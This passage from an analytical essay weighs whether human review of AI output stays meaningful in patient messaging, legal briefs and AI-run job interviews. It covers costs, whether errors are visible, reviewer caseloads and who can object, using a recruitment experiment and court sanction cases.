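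People may not stay involved, though, because rules and settings can change. Users of Claude delegated more in a product that no longer required them to take part in each step, and a hospital could make a similar change for routine messages. Delays like those in the PSG experiment might create pressure to reduce human involvement. The AI contacted applicants sooner, but the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 to 6.7 days because the files waited for a recruiter. The firm could shorten the queue by hiring reviewers or by letting the AI reject the weakest applicants. Chicago Booth suggests that machine screening could become machine selection, though Jabarian thinks today's voice agents are best suited to structured, high-volume jobs.

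Low wages slow the shift from human to AI interviewers. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview by a person costs about $2.48 in a low-wage market, while one by AI costs between $1.30 and $3.03, so AI may cost more. In a high-wage market, where an interview by a person costs about $6.37, AI is cheaper even at the top of that range.

The argument is weakest where it extends from creative work, such as posters, to consequential decisions about patients and job applicants. Even if people want to check creative work and always will, these decisions differ from it in several ways that affect whether a person is involved and what that person can achieve.

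| | Concert poster | Reply to a patient | Court brief | Job application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears most of the loss? | The promoter | The patient | The client, the other side and the court | The rejected applicant |
| Is an error visible? | Usually | Sometimes, but rarely if something is missing | After someone looks up the source | Almost never, if it is a wrong rejection |
| Is there a correct answer? | No | Often | For citations, yes | Only in part |
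| How many cases per person? | A few | Up to 20 a day | A few | Often more than 20 a day |
| Can the affected person object? | She makes the decision herself | By writing back, if she notices | Through the other side's response and the judge | Only with access to the reasons and someone who can change the result |

An organisation is more likely to keep a person in the decision if it could be held liable or if someone could object. That person is less effective when errors are hidden, caseloads are large or losses fall on someone else.

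People have more reason to check output carefully when they would bear the loss from a mistake. The promoter has good reason to check her poster because she would have to pay for a reprint. A recruiter who wrongly rejects an applicant loses very little, since PSG has a steady supply of others. The law often requires a reviewer because mistakes harm outsiders, but an employer that doesn't bear that harm has less reason to pay for the reviewer's time. Fines shift some of the loss to those responsible, but the $1,000 fine in Louisiana was probably worth less than a few hours of the lawyer's work.

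Review works best on mistakes that attract attention, such as the patient who reported no fun. It can appear more reliable than it is because people remember the absurd errors that somebody corrected. In hiring, a wrongful rejection can remain undetected forever. PSG learns when a new employee leaves after two weeks, but never learns that a rejected applicant would have stayed for five years. Its recruiters therefore get feedback only on the people they hire, and even years of experience may not teach them which rejections were wrong.

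If the promoter prefers the saxophonist on the left, her choice settles what the poster looks like, and there is no correct answer to prove her wrong. A doctor who changes a correct dose to an incorrect one also affects the outcome, but makes it worse. Where a correct answer exists, a person improves the result only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, which becomes harder as the AI improves. Other software may then take over the check. Charlotin has built a program that checks references automatically, and Hicks describes free tools that compare citations with real court records.

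People have a more secure role in questions that facts don't settle, such as how much risk of a missed illness is acceptable or how much experience a job should require. But an organisation can often answer these questions once, in advance, as the bank did when it set its loan threshold, and then nobody has to be involved in individual decisions.

Generative AI tends to increase reviewers' caseloads, because it produces drafts and interviews faster than people can review them. The promoter can spend an evening on one poster, whereas Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite figures of up to 20 patient messages and 50 minutes in the inbox per day, or two and a half minutes per message. At PSG, a core group of 43 recruiters handled 90% of the applications. Each handled nearly 1,500 in three months, or more than 20 per working day, although some applicants dropped out before a recruiter had to decide.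 Listening to 20 AI interviews of median length would take over three hours.

A chance to object brings in someone who has a strong motive to find the error and may know facts that the reviewer doesn't. Courts have the most developed system for this. The airline's lawyers in *Mata* had good reason to look for the missing cases, and the judge had to address their complaint. A patient can write back if a reply makes no sense, but she won't object to an omission in a note she hasn't read.

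PSG's applicants had only a limited way to object. Those in the third group could choose their interviewer, and 78% of those who chose picked the AI, perhaps because it was available immediately. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that offering a choice benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones. Choosing an interviewer also doesn't let an applicant contest a rejection. To do that, the applicant who cared for her father would have to learn that the gap in her employment had counted against her, and then reach a recruiter willing to reopen the file.
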